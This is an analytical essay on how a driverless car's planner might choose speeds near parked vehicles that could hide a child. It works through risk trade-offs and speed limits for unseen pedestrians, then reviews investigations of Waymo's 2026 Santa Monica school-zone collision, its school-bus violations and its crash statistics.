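| 30 km/h | 6.0 m | stops | 4.8 s |

Slowing by just 5 km/h takes the impact from 24 km/h down to 7, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

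In the emergency, protecting the child meant giving the passenger a 3.6% chance of serious injury. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h a few seconds earlier gives the child the same protection and delays the passenger by only 1.8 seconds for every 100 metres. But the car has to slow down at every parked van, and almost none of them has a child behind it.

Let h be the chance that a child steps out as the car passes, and λ the number of seconds of passengers' time that the planner will give up to prevent one serious injury. At 50 km/h the child's risk from braking is 0.09, so slowing to 40 over 100 metres is worthwhile if

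$$0.09\,h\,\lambda > 1.8$$

Suppose h is one in a million, a figure invented for illustration. The planner then slows down only if it is set to count a serious injury as worse than losing 20 million seconds of passengers' time, which is about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Outside a school in the morning, h might be a hundred times higher, and the threshold would drop to 56 hours. Almost everyone would accept losing 56 hours, spread over thousands of passengers, to spare a child a serious injury. Even 5,600 hours seems reasonable, though people could reasonably disagree.

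The planner can also reduce the delay by slowing only where its view is blocked. Driving at 40 km/h for the last 30 metres before the van adds about half a second, ignoring the time spent slowing down and speeding up again, which lowers the threshold from 5,600 hours to about 1,700.

### Setting a speed for someone the car can't see

Driving at 40 km/h works in the street scene partly by luck. If the child had stepped out 8 metres ahead instead of 12, the car would have hit her at 20 km/h. A planner therefore needs a way to choose a speed without knowing whether or when anyone will appear.

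One method is to add imaginary people to the list of objects and plan as though they were real. Wherever something blocks the sensors' view of a place close to the lane, such as the space just beyond the van, the planner adds a child who is about to walk out. It removes her once the car has moved far enough for the sensors to show that the space is empty.

The speed this requires depends on how much room the car leaves. Suppose there is a gap c between the side of the van and the car's path, and the child moves at speed u. After she comes into view, she takes c/u seconds to reach the path, and in that time the car would travel vc/u metres. If the car can stop within that distance, no moment for her to appear is a bad one. Either she is far enough ahead for the car to stop, or she is so close that its front will be past before she gets there. The condition is

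$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le \frac{vc}{u} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \le 2b\left(\frac{c}{u} - \rho\right)$$

With the same delay and braking as before, the highest speeds are:

| Gap beside the van | Child walks (1.5 m/s) | Child runs (3 m/s) | Child sprints (5 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 27 km/h | 8 km/h | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 46 km/h | 17 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 2 m | 65 km/h | 27 km/h | 12 km/h |

(She could still run into the side of the car, which is usually less dangerous than being in front of it.)

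Half a metre of extra room raises the speed that is safe for a walking child from 27 to 46 km/h, so a planner could often protect her by moving the car over instead of slowing down. In the street scene, though, moving over brings the car closer to the cyclist.

A common objection to driving this way is that a car that allows for everything that might happen would never move, and so would be useless. As the zero in the table shows, no speed is safe with a metre of room if a child sprints out, and a street lined with parked cars has a gap a child could sprint from every few metres.

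The objection defeats a planner that must guarantee the safety of every possible child, but not one that multiplies the danger by its probability, as in the calculation with h and λ. In that calculation, the time lost grows without limit as the speed approaches zero, so the planner always keeps the car moving. But a car using this planner will occasionally hit a child, and the planner needs a value for h. A company with a large fleet could estimate h by counting how often people step out from between parked vehicles on different streets and at different hours. Sprinting children are rare, so the company would need a great many passes to estimate well how often they appear, and a company that earns money from fast rides has some reason to guess low.

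Another reply keeps the guarantee but limits what the car has to allow for. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this for following distances by assuming that the vehicle in front brakes no harder than a fixed value. A regulator could likewise require cars to allow for a walking child beside any parked vehicle and a running child near a school at drop-off time. It could test compliance on a track, whereas h and λ might be hard to find in a company's software or, in a learned policy, not written down at all. The guarantee would not cover a child who runs out on an ordinary street, so the planner would also need the probabilities for that case.

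### The collision in Santa Monica

Much the same problem arose with a real car in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The most detailed official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them.

At about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning, a driverless Waymo dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school, then turned left and drove on with nobody inside. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and quickly crossed the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries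 that did not need an ambulance.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph stretch had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Both stretches were school zones.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed.

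The road-safety agency NHTSA describes the scene a little differently in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NTSB's account of how the vehicles were standing is probably more reliable, because it came five weeks later and draws on video from the school and the car. Either way, a tall vehicle hid the child until she was almost in the car's path.

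The car was travelling at almost exactly 27 km/h, the table's limit for a walking child and a one-metre gap. The NTSB does not give the gap, but this child was moving faster than walking pace.

#### The attentive driver

Waymo defends the car by citing its peer-reviewed model, according to which a fully attentive human driver would still have hit the girl, at about 14 mph. The company's usual benchmark for such comparisons, described on its safety data pages, is a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. Such a driver is sober and already looking at the right place, so they do better than most real drivers would.

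A model like this takes a situation as given and works out what the driver could still do. It starts when the hazard comes into view, allows the time an alert person needs to respond, then applies the brakes and calculates the speed at contact. Waymo's post does not give the response time or the braking it assumed. The Robot Report pointed out in January that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

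The claim is at least plausible in size. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre, so the squares show how much room each driver had to brake:

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253 \qquad 17^2 - 14^2 = 93$$

The Waymo had about 2.7 times as much braking distance as the imagined human, or 3.2 metres against 1.2 if both braked at 8 m/s². A car at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second. The company is in effect claiming that its car began braking that much sooner than an alert person would, which is plausible for a computer.

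The objection to Waymo's comparison is that a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. The comparison seems to assume the human driver was also going 17 mph, in which case it measures only how quickly each reacted and doesn't assess the speed the car chose before the girl appeared.

By Waymo's own figures, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 mph when she came into view at the same distance and had braked just as hard. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 225, and on the same scale the car had room for 253. It would also have rolled less far before the brakes acted. Any speed below about 15.9 mph would have been enough. Even the slower-reacting human would have stopped from about 13 mph, if the car took about 0.2 seconds to begin braking.

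Staying at 15 mph for those last 40 feet would have added about a fifth of a second to the trip. The car had no passengers, so the slower speed would not have delayed or endangered anyone inside.

This is easier to see in hindsight. The car could not have predicted that this girl would cross at that moment, and a rule that protected her would have to apply on every similar street. But a planner should allow for a hidden child on a street beside a school at drop-off time, and the car had just left the school's front door. A person who knew all that and still drove past the queue at 17 mph would be within the speed limit but perhaps a bit less careful than Waymo's comparison suggests.

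Waymos follow the speed limit in school zones and many human drivers do not, says Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He also says that the collision with the child would have been much more severe at a higher speed. KQED reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

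In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton argues that the Waymo was probably over the limit moments earlier, since it was doing 17 mph so soon after the 15 mph stretch. This is possible but unproven, because the car had recently turned and may still have been gaining speed. Gentle acceleration could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in that distance. Newton also writes that NTSB concluded the car did not behave recklessly, but NTSB's preliminary account contains no such conclusion.

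#### What the investigators are asking

NHTSA opened its evaluation on 28 January 2026 to examine whether the car used "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians about. The agency will also examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted limits, and what Waymo did after the impact. These questions are much closer to the objection about speed than to Waymo's comparison of reactions.

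The agency then sent Waymo a long list of questions, including how the company maps school zones and sets speeds there, how often its cars have driven through them, and how the cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers, which were apparently redacted. Those answers would show whether the planner treats a school street differently at 8:30 in the morning than at midnight.

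Neither investigation has produced a public finding. In September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary, and the agency had not determined the probable cause. There has been no report that NHTSA has closed its evaluation or escalated it.

### School zones and school buses

Two other inquiries concern how driverless cars behave where children are likely to be.

On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), opened on 9 October, covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries. The agency has so far agreed only to consider the petition. If the videos show what the petitioner says, the fault would be simpler than Waymo's in Santa Monica, because obeying a posted limit doesn't require judging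 whether people might be hidden from view.

The case against Waymo's cars has more evidence behind it. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, and stay stopped for as long as the children need. Children cross in front of the bus, where approaching drivers may not see them, so the law in effect makes every driver allow for a child who might be there.

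NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then drove on before it had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. School officials in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car started moving again while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

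Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children are being picked up and dropped off. An email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asked the company whether it would. Waymo refused, saying it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Pausing service would have removed the danger these cars posed to children at the busiest times, but also any benefit from replacing human drivers who pass school buses too.

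In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo had said that every affected car had the software fix by a date in November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after that date. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March. This suggests some improvement, but police do not cite every violation, and the query is still open.

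At least one of the later incidents involved an error by a remote assistant as well as the driving software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt. NTSB is still investigating this and similar incidents.

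Here the car had safely stopped, then moved again on bad advice. It could have stayed stopped while its own sensors still detected a stop arm, which would have meant a short wait. Riggs, who has looked into the school-bus cases, told KQED that the Waymos were not entirely at fault in all of them.

### How often a real dilemma arises

None of these incidents required a choice between an occupant's safety and a pedestrian's. The car in Santa Monica was empty and braked in its lane, and the cars in Austin only had to wait.

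There is little direct evidence of how often such a choice arises, partly because crash reports seldom record what else the driver could have done. Waymo's crash counts give a rough idea. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) with no human driver. They had seven pedestrian crashes and two single-vehicle crashes that injured someone. A crash in which a car hit a wall to save a pedestrian would normally be counted as a single-vehicle crash.

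Even if all nine had involved a choice between an occupant and a pedestrian, that would be one such choice every 30 million miles. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would face one about every 3,000 years. Most of the nine probably involved no such choice, and the Santa Monica case, which is presumably among the seven, did not. But the true number could be higher than nine, because a car that swerved into another vehicle would appear in a different category, and a dilemma that ended without an injury would appear in none of these categories.

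If such a situation arises once every 30 million miles, a fleet that drives 3 billion miles a year would face a hundred of them annually, so a company can't dismiss the question just because no single passenger is likely to encounter one.

Ordinary pedestrian crashes are far more common among human drivers. Waymo estimates that average drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 93 crashes that injured someone in the pedestrian category, where its cars had seven:

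| Crashes with an injury | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Per million miles, the pedestrian rate is 0.03 for Waymo and 0.34 for the human benchmark.

Waymo made these calculations itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA and publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymos drive most. Seven is a small number, and chance could easily have made it 3 or 14, but even 14 would be a reduction of about 85%. Waymo also raises the human figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction 89%.

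The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it can't produce a crash rate for its attentive driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. The figures also don't adjust for the time of day. A careful driver would presumably have had fewer than 93 of these crashes, so the question from Santa Monica remains open here too. The data also can't separate the benefit of a car's quick reactions from the benefit of the speeds it chose.

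These crash figures are relevant to the worry that a company could shift risk from its passengers to people outside the car. Injury crashes fell by 82% overall, and those involving pedestrians fell by 93%. If Waymo's software favours the people inside, the effect is too small to show in these totals.
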